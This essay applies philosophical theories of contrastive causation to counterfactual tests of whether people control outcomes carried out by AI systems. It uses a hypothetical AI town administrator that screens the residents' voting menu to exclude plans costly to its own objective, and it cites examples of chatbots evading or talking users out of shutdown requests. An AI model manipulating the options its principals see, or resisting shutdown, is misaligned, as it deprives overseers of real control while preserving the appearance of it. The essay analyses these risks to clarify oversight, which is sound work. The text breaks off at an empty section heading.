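# Which alternative choices count in counterfactual tests of human control

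## What a counterfactual test of human control asks

A counterfactual test of human control compares what happened with what would have happened if people had chosen differently. People control an outcome, at least to some degree, if a different choice would have changed it, but not if it would have happened anyway. Philosophers use such comparisons to analyse causation, and AI researchers use them to say when a machine is under its operator's control. The test's result depends on which alternative choices and outcomes it compares, and an AI system that writes the list of options has a good deal of influence over both.

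A counterfactual test of human control rests on the idea of difference-making. A choice makes a difference to an outcome when changing the choice would change the outcome. The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation on this idea in 1973. In his theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

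A woman comes home, flips a light switch up, and the hall light comes on. If she had left the switch down, the hall would have stayed dark, so she controls the light. This seems obvious only because everyone fills in the same details without noticing.

### Three blanks

A formula makes the details visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines the effect on an outcome Y of changing X from x′ to x, in circumstances B, as a subtraction:

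(Y when someone sets X to x, in B) − (Y when someone sets X to x′, in B)

"Sets" means fixing X from outside while leaving alone everything else that bears on Y. For example, air pressure drives both a barometer's needle and storms, so the two normally go together, but turning the needle by hand does not cause a storm. To use the formula, someone has to specify the other choice x′, a way of telling one value of Y from another, and the circumstances B, and a counterfactual test of control requires the same three things.

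The woman in the hall could have left the switch alone or flipped it with her left hand. If we compare what she did with leaving the switch alone, she controls the light. But the light would also have come on if she had used her left hand, so that comparison doesn't show control. Some philosophers therefore include the alternative in the causal claim, so that the claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies the alternative.

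A counterfactual test must also specify which outcomes count as different. Suppose a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim would have died sooner without dinner. If a death at a different minute counts as a different death, then dinner caused the death, which is hard to believe. Lewis rejected such fine distinctions as a general policy, partly because they produce so many spurious causes. But distinctions that are too coarse can make different outcomes count as the same, since every fatal poisoning can be described simply as a death.

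The test must also specify the circumstances, because they affect what a choice does. In a hall with a switch at each end, flipping the near switch up turns the light on if the far switch is down, turns it off if the far switch is up, and does nothing if the fuse has blown. Lewis's rule is to keep the past as it was until the moment of choice. The woman flipped the switch because night had fallen, so when we ask what would have happened if she hadn't, we should assume it was still night rather than infer that it was daytime and the hall was already bright.

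The simple test lets later events change in response to the choice, which can make it fail as a test of causation. In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. If the first hadn't fired, the second would have killed him. The death therefore doesn't depend on the first assassin's shot, even though her shot caused it, and Lewis had to complicate his theory to account for this. The test's answer still seems right about control, because the dictator would have died that day whether or not she fired.

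Control also seems to require more than one favourable comparison. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) explains causal control over an action with two conditions. For example, without the intention to raise my arm, the arm would stay down, and with the same intention in other similar circumstances, it would go up. A switch that works only when the far switch is down gives its user less control over the light than one that always works.

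### When an AI carries out the decision

The simple test can also be applied when a machine stands between the choice and the outcome. For example, a clinic manager tells an AI scheduling system to open the clinic on Saturdays, and it does. Under the simple test, she controls the opening hours if the clinic would have stayed closed had she told the system to keep it closed.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a formal version of the test for switching a system off. Its running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. H is the user's request and S is whether the system keeps running, with 0 meaning "shut down" for both. The system is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, which means that if the request were set to "shut down", the system would shut down with certainty. A chatbot that opened a new window to carry on the conversation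 would fail. But a chatbot that talked its user out of ever making the request could still pass, because the test sets the request by supposition. Carey and Everitt therefore require more than obedience.

Other definitions fill the blanks differently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) count a human as "in the loop" of a decision process if the process could produce no decision without that person's contribution. They call such a person a gate. A switch is someone who can step in and change the result of a process that runs by default without them. The gate definition compares the person's contribution with its absence, and the relevant outcome is whether the process produces any decision. A clerk who must sign every loan decision is a gate even if the machine picks every borrower. Baum and Laux also point out that whether someone is a gate or a switch depends on where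 one draws the boundary of the process. The driver of an automated car may have to confirm each lane change while the car chooses its own route, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing.

### A town and its surplus

A town has a surplus and asks an AI administrator how to spend it. Eight plans are feasible. The administrator puts some of them to the residents, they vote, and it carries out the winning plan. The figures below are made up for this example.

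| Plan | What the town gets | Value to residents | Cost to the AI's own objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A park | 50 | 0 |
| B | The same park with different trees | 51 | 0 |
| C | The same park with different trees again | 52 | 0 |
| D | The same park with a fourth choice of trees | 49 | 0 |
| E | A car park | 30 | 0 |
| F | A hospital wing | 75 | 4 |
| G | The return of the land the AI uses for computing | 90 | 8 |
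| H | Nothing | 10 | 0 |

These eight plans are the feasible set, which is everything the town could do with the money, whether or not anyone offers it. The menu is the shorter list that residents see. The menu-setter, here the AI, decides which feasible plans go on the menu. Here are three menus it might write.

| Menu | Plans | Best for residents | Worst for residents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
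| Narrow | A, B, C, D | C (52) | D (49) | 3 |
| Screened | A, C, E, H | C (52) | H (10) | 42 |
| Open | C, F, G, H | G (90) | H (10) | 80 |

Plan C is on all three menus, so suppose that residents vote for it each time. If they had voted for A on the narrow menu or the car park on the screened menu, they would have got that plan. On the open menu, a vote for G would have brought back the land. A different vote would have produced a different plan each time, so all three cases pass the simple test. A vote on any of the 70 possible four-plan menus drawn from the eight plans would also pass, because the test requires only two options and an administrator that carries out the vote.

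Yet the three votes settle very different things. On the narrow menu, the town gets a park whatever happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. Its example of a foregone conclusion is the sunrise. Someone who aims for the sun to come up tomorrow will succeed without controlling the sun. By the same reasoning, residents with the narrow menu control which trees they get but not whether they get a park.

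The screened menu is harder to fault if you look only at the options on it. The vote matters a great deal to the town, which could end up with nothing if residents vote carelessly. But the menu leaves out the two plans that residents would value most, which are also the only two that would leave the AI worse off. The narrow menu leaves them out too, so the AI has nothing to lose under either menu. If residents vote for what is best for them, both menus lead to C, which leaves the town 38 points worse off than G would have.

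As in the hall, each of the three blanks can be filled in more than one way. The alternatives to C could be the other three plans on the menu or the other seven in the feasible set. Two plans could count as different outcomes if their names differ, or only if their value to residents differs enough. The comparison could hold the menu fixed, or it could cover whether the administrator would have offered the hospital wing if residents had wanted it. The simple test takes the first option in each case. Which comparison would distinguish the three menus, and who is entitled to choose it?

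### Real and apparent choice

Tests like these matter because people could keep their formal choices while those choices came to decide very little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a path on which people hand over one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until they have formal authority but no effective influence. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) finds a precedent in Ming China. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to take executive power himself, which left the throne with more business than it could process. Officials came to draft the decisions, and the power to govern passed to them, though the emperor kept the Vermilion Brush, the exclusive authority to approve a draft or write a new one. An emperor in that position easily passes the simple test, because if he had written a different decision, it would have become the decree.

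In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking this kind of erosion. They identify three routes to it, one of which is AI control over which alternatives reach human decision-makers. Boudreaux thinks this route is the subtlest, and says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people would not know about the options an AI had excluded. People also can't rely on noticing that something is wrong. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* distinguishes feeling like an agent from actually causing what happens, and people could keep the feeling after they had stopped being the cause.

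*Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a forum post whose author professes to be confused about the answer, describes the bleakest view. On this view, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or group, could understand and predict people so well that it could bring about whatever outcome it wanted through their own decisions. A well-meaning one might preserve the experience of deliberating and choosing, but the choice would be fake in some sense. The post also describes a hope that people could limit the system, or insulate human decision-making from it, well enough to stay sovereign. One commenter suggests that the answer depends on how much the system's preferences leave open. If it cared even about the second at which someone sips water, it would arrange that person's surroundings to get the sip it preferred. But it would have no reason to interfere when people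 were choosing between outcomes it had no preference among, however well it could predict them.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that human influence can remain real even if a superintelligence foresees people's decisions or carries them out. On this view, the laws of physics already fix and carry out everything people do, and people still decide what to do. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* makes the same comparison with physics. The harder problem is that people are impressionable, and a superintelligence might change someone so thoroughly that the resulting decisions were no longer theirs. The essay's answer is to consider all the lives a person might have led, exclude those in which something rewrote the person's mind, and treat what the person decides across the remaining lives as the standard for their legitimate decisions. A commenter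 objects that people would more likely lose their agency by deferring to the AI and letting their skills decline. The author replies that the essay was answering a different claim, that human decisions must become unnecessary.

I-free of either picture's larger commitments, the town helps to separate prediction from the power to arrange.

Suppose the administrator knows that residents always vote for the plan with the highest value to them. If it offers C, F, G and H, they choose G, which lowers its own objective by 8. Its foreknowledge does not deprive them of anything. If it offers A, C, E and H, they choose C, and its objective loses nothing. The administrator does not tamper with anyone's mind in either case, so a rule against doing so would not catch the second menu. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* does allow that the options available in a person's possible lives are open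 to interpretation, and would leave that interpretation mostly to the person's own decisions, but a resident who has never heard of the hospital wing would struggle to judge which options were available.

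## Causation as a comparison with stated alternatives

Some philosophers build the comparison with alternatives into causation itself. People usually talk as if causation linked two things, a cause and an effect. Philosophers known as contrastivists think it links four: the cause, something that could have happened instead of the cause, the effect, and something that could have happened instead of the effect. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who argued in 2005 that causal relations have this form:

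c rather than C* causes e rather than E*

Here c and e are what actually happened, and C* and E* are contrast classes, the sets of alternatives to c and to e. Each set needs at least one member. In the simplest case, each set has exactly one, and the claim is true if the alternative effect would have happened had the alternative cause happened.

Other philosophers had already added alternatives to either the cause or the effect, but not both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Bas van Fraassen's 1980 work on explanation inspired an account of causation with alternatives to the effect, and Christopher Hitchcock's work in the 1990s led to one with alternatives to the cause.

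In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer adapts an example from Hitchcock that shows why we might want to state alternatives to both the cause and the effect. A railway switch has three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting the switch to local rather than broken caused them to arrive, but setting it to local rather than express didn't, because they would have arrived anyway. Setting it to local rather than express did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, but we can't say that without an alternative to the effect.

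### The captain's shout

Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) contains a harder case, in which a captain and his assistant set out to kill a man. The captain shouts "Fire!" and the assistant fires, but the man hears the shout, ducks and survives. The question is whether the shout saved his life.

If the captain had given no order, the assistant would not have fired and the man would have survived, so the shout did not save him compared with no order. It did save him compared with a silent order, because without the warning he would have died.

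Hitchcock doesn't think we need to choose between these answers. The captain deserves no praise for the man's survival, and if the captain had secretly wanted him to live, shouting would have been no more sensible than keeping quiet. We can say both without deciding whether the shout caused the survival. Hitchcock also objects more broadly that philosophers look for a single causal relation that either holds between two events or doesn't. He thinks there are many objective relations between events, and that different ones matter for different purposes.

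A counterfactual test of control has a similar problem, and in this case a wrong choice of alternative is easy to spot. The captain had a great deal of control over whether the man lived, because a silent order would have killed him. But anyone who compared the shout only with giving no order would conclude that the captain had no control.

Contrasts also affect what we can infer from a chain of causes. Suppose a terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites it off, so he presses the button with his left forefinger. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and using his left hand caused the explosion, but the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion. Schaffer argues that the comparison changes halfway. The bite made him press with his left finger rather than his right, while the bomb went off because he pressed with his left finger rather than walking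 away. Schaffer thinks we can safely infer that the first event in a chain caused the last if the comparison stays the same throughout. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, reject his theory but agree that the bite didn't cause the explosion. They conclude that difference-making doesn't always pass along a chain.

The same mistake is easy to make when an AI carries out a decision. Every plan on the town's narrow menu was for a park, and the vote made the winner plan C rather than plan B. The AI then gave the town a park by carrying out plan C rather than doing nothing. The residents would have had a park however they voted, so it would be wrong to conclude that the vote gave them one.

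### The nearest alternative

If nobody states the alternative, we need a rule for working out what would have happened instead. A natural rule is to change as little as possible, and David Lewis noticed that this causes trouble for his theory of causation. The smallest change that prevents an event often replaces it with a near copy, which has nearly the same effects.

McDonnell, in *The Non-occurrence of Events*, gives the example of Socrates, who died after drinking hemlock. The smallest change that would prevent that exact drink is for him to drink slightly less. He would still have died, so the hemlock seems not to have caused his death. Lewis, in *Causation As Influence*, replied that in such cases we imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history", with nothing similar in its place, rather than the nearest alternative.

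Suppose the town's residents choose plan A, which is worth 50 to them. The nearest alternative is plan B, which differs only in its trees and is worth 51. Compared with B, their choice changed the value of the outcome by 1. Compared with getting no park, which residents value at 10, it changed the value by 40. Both figures are correct, but they use different alternatives. An administrator that wanted the vote to look important could report the 40, even if it had never offered residents the chance to turn the park down.

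So should we always remove the cause completely? McDonnell thinks we should, but that we should treat the effect differently. Suppose Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it. There are two ways to imagine that an event didn't happen: we can remove it entirely or merely change it. McDonnell tries each on the cause and on the effect:

| What we do to the throw | What must happen to the breaking | Does the throw count as a cause? |
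|---|---|---|
| Change it in any way | It changes in some way | No, because a green ball would have broken the bottle in the same way |
| Change it in any way | It disappears completely | No, for the same reason |
| Remove it completely | It disappears completely | No, because some features, such as the colour of the glass, would remain |
| Remove it completely | It changes in some way | Yes |

Only the last combination gives the right answer, but it counts too many things as causes. A dog barking several streets away would be a cause, because the bark has some minute physical effect on how the bottle breaks. Removing the throw completely is also strange to imagine, since it is unclear whether that would leave a void where Suzy had been standing. McDonnell deals with both difficulties by counting only the features that matter in the context, which here are that somebody threw a ball and that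 the bottle smashed.

This repair brings back the problem of choosing a comparison. If plan A matters because it is a park, then removing A means removing B, C and D as well, but B is a good replacement if A matters for its trees. Stating the alternative avoids this guesswork, though McDonnell argues that contrastive theories face a related problem.

Lewis's later theory relies less on any single alternative, because it defines causation in terms of how the effect would vary across a range of alterations to the cause. McDonnell suggests that we can read it as an early form of contrastivism. Using a range also helps when testing for control, because someone who tries only one alternative might happen to pick the near copy.

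### When the alternatives disagree

When we consider several alternatives, the answer may differ from one to another. The philosopher Robert Northcott's version of the four-place theory allows for this. On his definition, c rather than C* causes e rather than E* if every alternative in C* would have led to an outcome in E*. If none would have, c is not a cause. If only some would have, the question has no answer. Northcott calls a case "uniform" when the answer is the same for every alternative, and he concludes that causation is well defined only in uniform cases.

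His example is a defence minister who takes office and ends up with a budget of $1 billion. To decide whether the appointment caused a higher budget, we compare the minister with the other people who could have taken the job, and the budget with all the budgets below $1 billion. If every rival would have ended up with less, the appointment caused a higher budget, and if none would have, it didn't. But if one rival would have got $0.5 billion and another $1.5 billion, we can't answer until someone says which rival they mean.

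The requirement applies only to the alternatives to the cause. Schaffer had also required that each alternative outcome result from at least one alternative cause, which would be a problem if no rival would have got exactly $0.7 billion. Northcott sees no need for this second requirement, because the minister still got more than any rival would have. Northcott's definition doesn't cover chance, though. If a single rival might have got either $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion depending on luck, we would have to compare probabilities.

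Some cases in genetics have only a few alternatives. In *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, Weber and De Bal (2015) discuss guinea pigs whose coat colour depends on a pair of genes. Animals with BB or Bb are black, and animals with bb are white. We can explain a guinea pig's white coat by saying that it has bb, since either of the other pairs would have made it black. Whether BB explains a black coat depends on the alternative, because the animal would have been white with bb but still black with Bb. Weber and De Bal think geneticists could avoid confusion by saying which alternative they mean.

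Votes can have the same problem. When the town's residents chose plan C from the screened menu, the alternatives were plan A (also a park), a car park and nothing. The town would still have got a park if they had voted for A, but not if they had voted for the car park or for nothing. So on Northcott's definition, there is no answer to whether their vote gave the town a park.

An administrator who sets the options can settle whether the residents' vote caused the town to get a park. Suppose the residents vote for plan C, which includes a park, and would get it whichever alternatives were offered. The alternatives are a car park, doing nothing, and plan A, which also includes a park. If the administrator removes plan A, the answer is yes, because both remaining alternatives would have left the town without a park. If the administrator instead removes the car park and the option of doing nothing,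 the answer is no, because plan A would also have given the town a park.

We can also ask whether the vote left the town better off. On the screened menu it did, because the residents value all the other plans less than C. If we add the hospital wing, there is no single answer, because they prefer the wing to C but prefer C to doing nothing. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, defines harm as being caused to be worse off, and says that this too depends on a contrast. By leaving the best plans off the menu, the administrator also leaves out the comparisons in which the town did badly. It therefore gets a clear verdict that the vote went well, whereas the full list of plans would have given no verdict.

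Northcott's definition is still useful here, because when the answer is undefined, we know that the alternatives give different answers and can look at them one at a time. A test that always returned yes or no would hide those differences.

### Causes that are too fine or too coarse

A causal claim can also mislead by describing the cause in too much or too little detail. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. If we say that she pecked because the patch was scarlet, we wrongly suggest that she wouldn't have pecked at a crimson one, and if we say that she pecked because it was coloured, we wrongly suggest that she would have pecked at a green one. Saying that she pecked because it was red avoids both mistakes. Philosophers call a cause proportional to its effect when its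 description includes what the effect required and nothing more.

Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that only proportional causes are causes. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet patch. If the patch hadn't been scarlet, it would have been another shade of red and the pigeon would still have pecked, so on their view the patch's being scarlet didn't cause the pecking. McDonnell objects that this rules out too much. Hemlock would no longer count as a cause of Socrates' death, since many other poisons would have killed him. Suzy's throwing a red ball at a bottle wouldn't count as a cause of its breaking, since a ball of another colour would also have broken it. McDonnell would keep proportionality as a feature of good explanations, but allow causal claims to be true even when they include irrelevant detail.

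For a test of control, the stricter standard seems more useful. The fact that the town got a park by carrying out plan C doesn't tell us whether choosing C over the other plans mattered. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* describes a control variable as something that, when changed, leads to systematic changes in whatever we are interested in. The intention to raise an arm is a control variable for the movement. The exact state of the person's brain is too fine-grained to be one, because many slightly different brain states would have gone with the same intention and the same raised arm. This is also why it is usually easier to influence people by giving them information than by interfering with their neurons.

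In the guinea pig example, the control variable for coat colour is whether the animal has at least one B allele. Changing BB to Bb changes the genes but not the coat colour. In the town example, the vote on the narrow menu is a control variable for the trees but not for whether there is a park. Only the administrator can change whether there is a park, because that requires changing the menu and only the administrator can change it.

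A description of the residents' power can also be too coarse. The administrator might report that the town has a park because residents were free to vote. On the screened menu, the same freedom could have produced a car park, so it doesn't explain the park. "Residents decide how to spend the surplus" is also too coarse if they can choose only among some of the ways to spend it. To state their control accurately, we would have to say which changes in their votes would change the outcome, and how.

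### Whether contrasts belong to causation or to conversation

Many philosophers accept that we compare alternatives when we talk about causes, but deny that causation itself includes them. They are called invariantists because they think the truth of a causal claim doesn't vary with the conversation, while contextualists think it can. Much of the argument between them concerns a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes. Forest rangers would say the lightning caused it. In an example from Hilary Putnam, visitors from Venus see such a fire and blame the oxygen in the atmosphere. The fire needed both, so an invariantist can say that both were causes and that each group mentions the one it finds informative. The rangers don't mention the oxygen because they already know about it.

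Schaffer replies that no invariantist has worked out this explanation in detail. The ordinary rules of conversation require people to be truthful, informative, clear and relevant. A ranger who blamed the oxygen would break only the rule about relevance, and Schaffer doesn't think that is enough to explain why the claim sounds false.

Montminy and Russo try to fill in the missing explanation. They suspect that the rangers would accept that oxygen was *a* cause of the fire, even if the rangers saw no point in saying so. They also point out that emphasis can make a true statement sound false even when no causes are involved. For example, it is illegal to drive on the right in the UK at noon, but stressing "at noon" suggests that it is legal at other times. In the same way, "Socrates died because he drank hemlock *at noon*" suggests that he could safely have drunk it at dusk. The emphasis affects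 what people take from the sentence, and we don't need an extra place in the causal relation to explain that.

The two sides may partly be discussing different things. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that philosophers have confused a broad notion of cause, which ignores what people find relevant, with a narrower one that takes it into account. The broad notion isn't much help in judging control. Under the narrower notion, the vote might well count as a cause of the park if the administrator would have built nothing without a vote. But the residents still couldn't have avoided the park by voting differently.

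The comparisons concern more than language, even if invariantists are right about the word "cause". Setting the switch to local rather than broken got the passengers to the station, but setting it to local rather than express didn't. Both facts depend on the tracks. The forum essay *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* makes the same point about electronics. We can swap a resistor in a circuit and see what happens, so the answer to "what if the resistor were different?" is a fact about the world. We mainly decide for ourselves which of these questions to ask.

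Bebb (2021), in *Demarcating Contextualism and Contrastivism*, argues that philosophers too often treat contrastivism as just another form of contextualism. On the contrastivist view, a sentence such as "the switch caused them to arrive" is incomplete, and the context supplies the missing alternatives unless we state them. People who disagree about whether a town controls its budget could therefore agree about every comparison, but they would still have to argue about which comparisons matter.

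### Who fixes the alternatives

Montminy and Russo have a more direct objection to letting speakers fix the alternatives. They agree that causes make a difference and that finding the difference requires a comparison, but they think the circumstances determine which alternatives are relevant. On their account, c causes e if both happened and at least one relevant alternative to c would have led to something significantly different from e. The complete absence of c is always relevant, and so is anything between c and its absence. If an assassin puts 10 milligrams of poison in someone's coffee, the relevant alternatives include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none. Very remote possibilities generally aren't relevant.

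Montminy and Russo think that contrastivists have confused changes in the conversation with changes in the facts. Northcott, for example, tells the captain's story in two ways. In one, a crowd is carrying the victim away through a market, and the captain has lost sight of his assistant. He has to shout to have any chance of killing the man, who would otherwise escape. In the other, the captain and his assistant are on a balcony with plenty of time. They have agreed that the captain will signal by lifting a finger, but he shouts on impulse. Northcott says that the shout saved the man in the balcony version but not in the market version. Montminy and Russo agree, but they object that he has described two different situations, so the different answers are no evidence that the conversation matters.

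This is a good objection to Northcott's use of the example, but we can keep the facts fixed and still get two answers. On the balcony, the man would have died if the captain had lifted his finger, and would have lived if the captain had called off the attack. Montminy and Russo may be right about which comparison we mean when we say that the shout saved him, but we need both comparisons to describe the captain's control over the man's life.

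Their case against relying on the conversation is stronger when nobody has an alternative in mind. Suppose a king eats some soup and dies, and people wonder whether the two events are connected, but nobody discusses what else he might have eaten. Schaffer acknowledges that the conversation doesn't seem to supply the contrasts his theory needs. But it would be odd to conclude that the soup couldn't have caused the king's death, because the obvious alternative is no soup, whether or not anyone has thought of it. This matters for control because if the alternatives had to come from the residents' conversation, an administrator could remove the hospital wing from the comparison by not mentioning it.

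Allowing any alternative at all doesn't work either. The lecture slides *Contrastive Causation* give the example of a speaker who eats a full English breakfast and then gives a talk. If the speaker had eaten poisoned porridge instead, there would have been no talk, but few people would say the breakfast caused the talk. The slides conclude that contrastivists need a rule for which alternatives are admissible, and suggest that it should take account of the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people involved, and the assumptions and values of whoever is judging the case. They add that once we have specified all this, we no longer need to mention the contrasts. That may be true when everyone accepts the same rule. But when people argue about whether an AI left them in control, they disagree partly about the rule, so it helps to state the alternatives openly.

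The choice between these theories also affects how easily a menu-setter can produce a favourable verdict. Northcott requires all the alternatives to agree, while Montminy and Russo require only one that leads to a significantly different outcome. Suppose the administrator replaces one of four nearly identical parks on a menu with the option of doing nothing. Northcott's definition no longer lets us say whether choosing a particular park gave the town a park. Montminy and Russo's account implies that it did, provided doing nothing counts as a relevant alternative. The administrator can get this result by adding one option that it expects nobody to choose.

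Saying that the world fixes the alternatives doesn't remove them from the administrator's control, because the administrator is part of the world. If remote possibilities don't count, a plan may not count simply because the administrator would never offer it. Montminy and Russo partly answer this problem by also counting alternatives that some norm supports, whether statistical, moral or of another kind. The hospital wing could therefore be relevant despite being unlikely, if the administrator had a duty to offer it.

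## How law, norms and defaults fix the comparison

In practice, courts decide which alternatives count by comparing what people did with what they had a duty to do. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant broke a duty of care and that the breach caused some damage. The usual test is whether the damage would have happened "but for" the breach. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts replace the breach with lawful conduct, rather than simply imagining it away, and replace the damage with a better outcome for the person who suffered it. The question is then whether the victim would have done better if the defendant had acted lawfully, which has the four-place form of Schaffer's general theory.

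Lawful conduct is only one possible source of alternatives. We could also compare what happened with what normally happens, with a stated default, or with every choice that was feasible.

### Lawful conduct

The standard example is the *Empire Jamaica*, a ship that had a collision while an officer without a certificate was on watch. A Hong Kong ordinance required the ship's first and second mates to hold certificates. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *The "Empire Jamaica"* (1956), the House of Lords had to decide whether the owners could still limit their liability. Philosophers usually tell a simpler story about an unlicensed pilot who fell asleep. The owners broke the law by hiring him, but the breach didn't cause the collision, because he was generally competent and a licence wouldn't have kept him awake.

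Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, points out a gap in this reasoning. The owners could have obeyed the law by hiring a licensed pilot or by keeping the ship in port, and if they had kept it in port, there would have been no collision. "Lawful conduct" therefore covers at least two alternatives, which lead to opposite answers.

Broadbent solves this by allowing only comparisons in which the defendant does no more than meet the duty. The claimants can't insist on one particular way of meeting it. In the ship case, they need a scenario in which the owners obey the law and nothing goes wrong, and their only one is that the ship stays in port. The law didn't require that, so the comparison is inadmissible and the claim fails.

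Broadbent tests his rule on an imaginary accident. Jane is walking home very drunk, which in her country is a breach of duty to other road users. Richard's car swerves onto the pavement and hits her. The accident would not have happened without both her drunken walk and his swerve. Yet Jane could have met her duty by walking the same route sober, and the car would still have hit her. If Richard had met his duty by keeping his car on the road, it would not have hit her. On Broadbent's rule, his breach caused the damage and hers didn't, as almost anyone would say. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, similarly require that the "wrongful aspect" of the defendant's conduct caused the injury.

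Broadbent also separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Judges decide which comparison is appropriate as a question of law, based on statute, precedent and policy. Whether the breach made a difference within that comparison is a question of fact, to be settled on the evidence. A test of control could separate the two questions in the same way.

The legal answer can change when the purpose changes. If a speeding driver hits someone, the victim ordinarily has to show that the accident wouldn't have happened at the speed limit. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, observes that this can be hard to prove, so the law may do too little to discourage carelessness. He proposes asking whether the harm would have occurred if the driver hadn't been driving at all. Under that test, the owners of the *Empire Jamaica* would lose the argument about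 causation on the same facts, since the ship wouldn't have collided if she hadn't sailed. *Proximate Cause Explained* discusses the related doctrine that limits which causes create liability. It accepts that such questions are often deeply normative, but rejects the view that judges use the doctrine merely to disguise their moral judgements.

I think the main problem with using lawful conduct as the comparison in a test of control is that it shows whether a breach caused the outcome, not whether someone controlled it. The owners could have prevented the collision by staying in port, so in one sense they controlled whether it happened, even though their breach didn't cause it. The slides *Contrastive Causation* note that the lawful course may not have been among the owners' options, and that it makes no difference whether they knew the law. The approach also provides no comparison where there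 is no duty, and so no breach to replace, as when no law governs what an AI administrator must put on its menus.

### What people treat as normal

Most people pick alternatives without consulting the law, and psychologists have studied how they do it. The best-known experiment uses a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take them anyway. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, asked some participants whether Professor Smith caused the problem and others whether the assistant did. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the person caused the problem was 5.2 for the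 professor and 2.8 for the assistant, although both had taken a pen.

Hitchcock and Knobe report these averages in *Cause and Norm* (2009) without giving the number of participants. They attribute the gap to which alternatives people imagine. When something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place, so they readily think of the professor leaving the pen alone but seldom of the assistant giving up a pen she was entitled to take.

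To test whether people simply wanted to blame the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe gave a questionnaire to 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in the subject. In one story, a hospital pharmacist and a doctor both sign off on a drug, the doctor against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Nobody deserves blame for a recovery, but agreement that the doctor's decision caused it averaged 3.9, against 2.5 for the pharmacist's. Another story involved only a machine, which short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery together. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, against 2.7 for the black wire. Calculated from the published test statistics, the gaps are about 0.74 and 1.03 standard deviations, assuming that the groups were of similar size. The philosophers answered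 in the same way as everyone else.

The basic effect has held up. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, ran five preregistered experiments with 2,688 people. In the first, Mark smokes at a music festival while Lauren launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are hurt. Each of the 195 people in the analysis read one version of the story. Those who read that the festival had banned smoking rated Mark as much more of a cause than those whose version mentioned no rule, by 1.01 standard deviations.

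But Güver and Kneer also tested rules that had nothing to do with the fire. In one version, Mark broke a dress code, and his causal rating rose by 0.63 standard deviations. In another, the organisers had asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark didn't wear his. That raised his rating by 0.45 standard deviations, though wearing the cap would not have prevented the fire.

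This is a problem for the idea that norms work by selecting alternatives, which Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky, Jonathan Phillips and others have developed in different versions. In the model Icard and his colleagues proposed in 2017, people judge an abnormal factor by whether it was necessary for the outcome, and a normal factor by whether it was sufficient. The missing cap wasn't necessary for the injuries. Güver and Kneer conclude that people want to blame rule-breakers and exaggerate their causal role to justify the blame. That doesn't explain the red wire, which nobody blames. I think both processes are real, and that researchers have established the effect of relevant rules much more firmly than any single explanation of it.

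The second experiment suggests a remedy. Its 287 participants each saw the version without a rule beside a version with one. The smoking ban still made a difference of 0.70 standard deviations, but the effects of the dress code and the cap fell to 0.09 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. More than 80% of those who read about the cap gave both smokers the same causal rating. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment with a new story.

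The fact that people pick alternatives this way doesn't show that they should, but Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the habit is useful. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times a page. We would do better to find another reviewer than to use the word less, because we are unlikely to meet such a reviewer again. In general, it makes sense to change the unusual part of a situation and leave the rest alone.

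That advice works badly when the problem is itself normal. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people blend what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single sense of the normal. If an administrator has offered screened menus for ten years, a resident who wonders what else the town might have done will probably think of another park. The longer the practice lasts, the less likely anyone is to compare it with something else. People's values also affect the comparison. *Cause and Norm* cites an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights made different causal judgements about the same acts. Residents who disagree about whether the AI deserves its land might therefore also disagree about whether its menu deprived the town of anything.

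### Stated defaults

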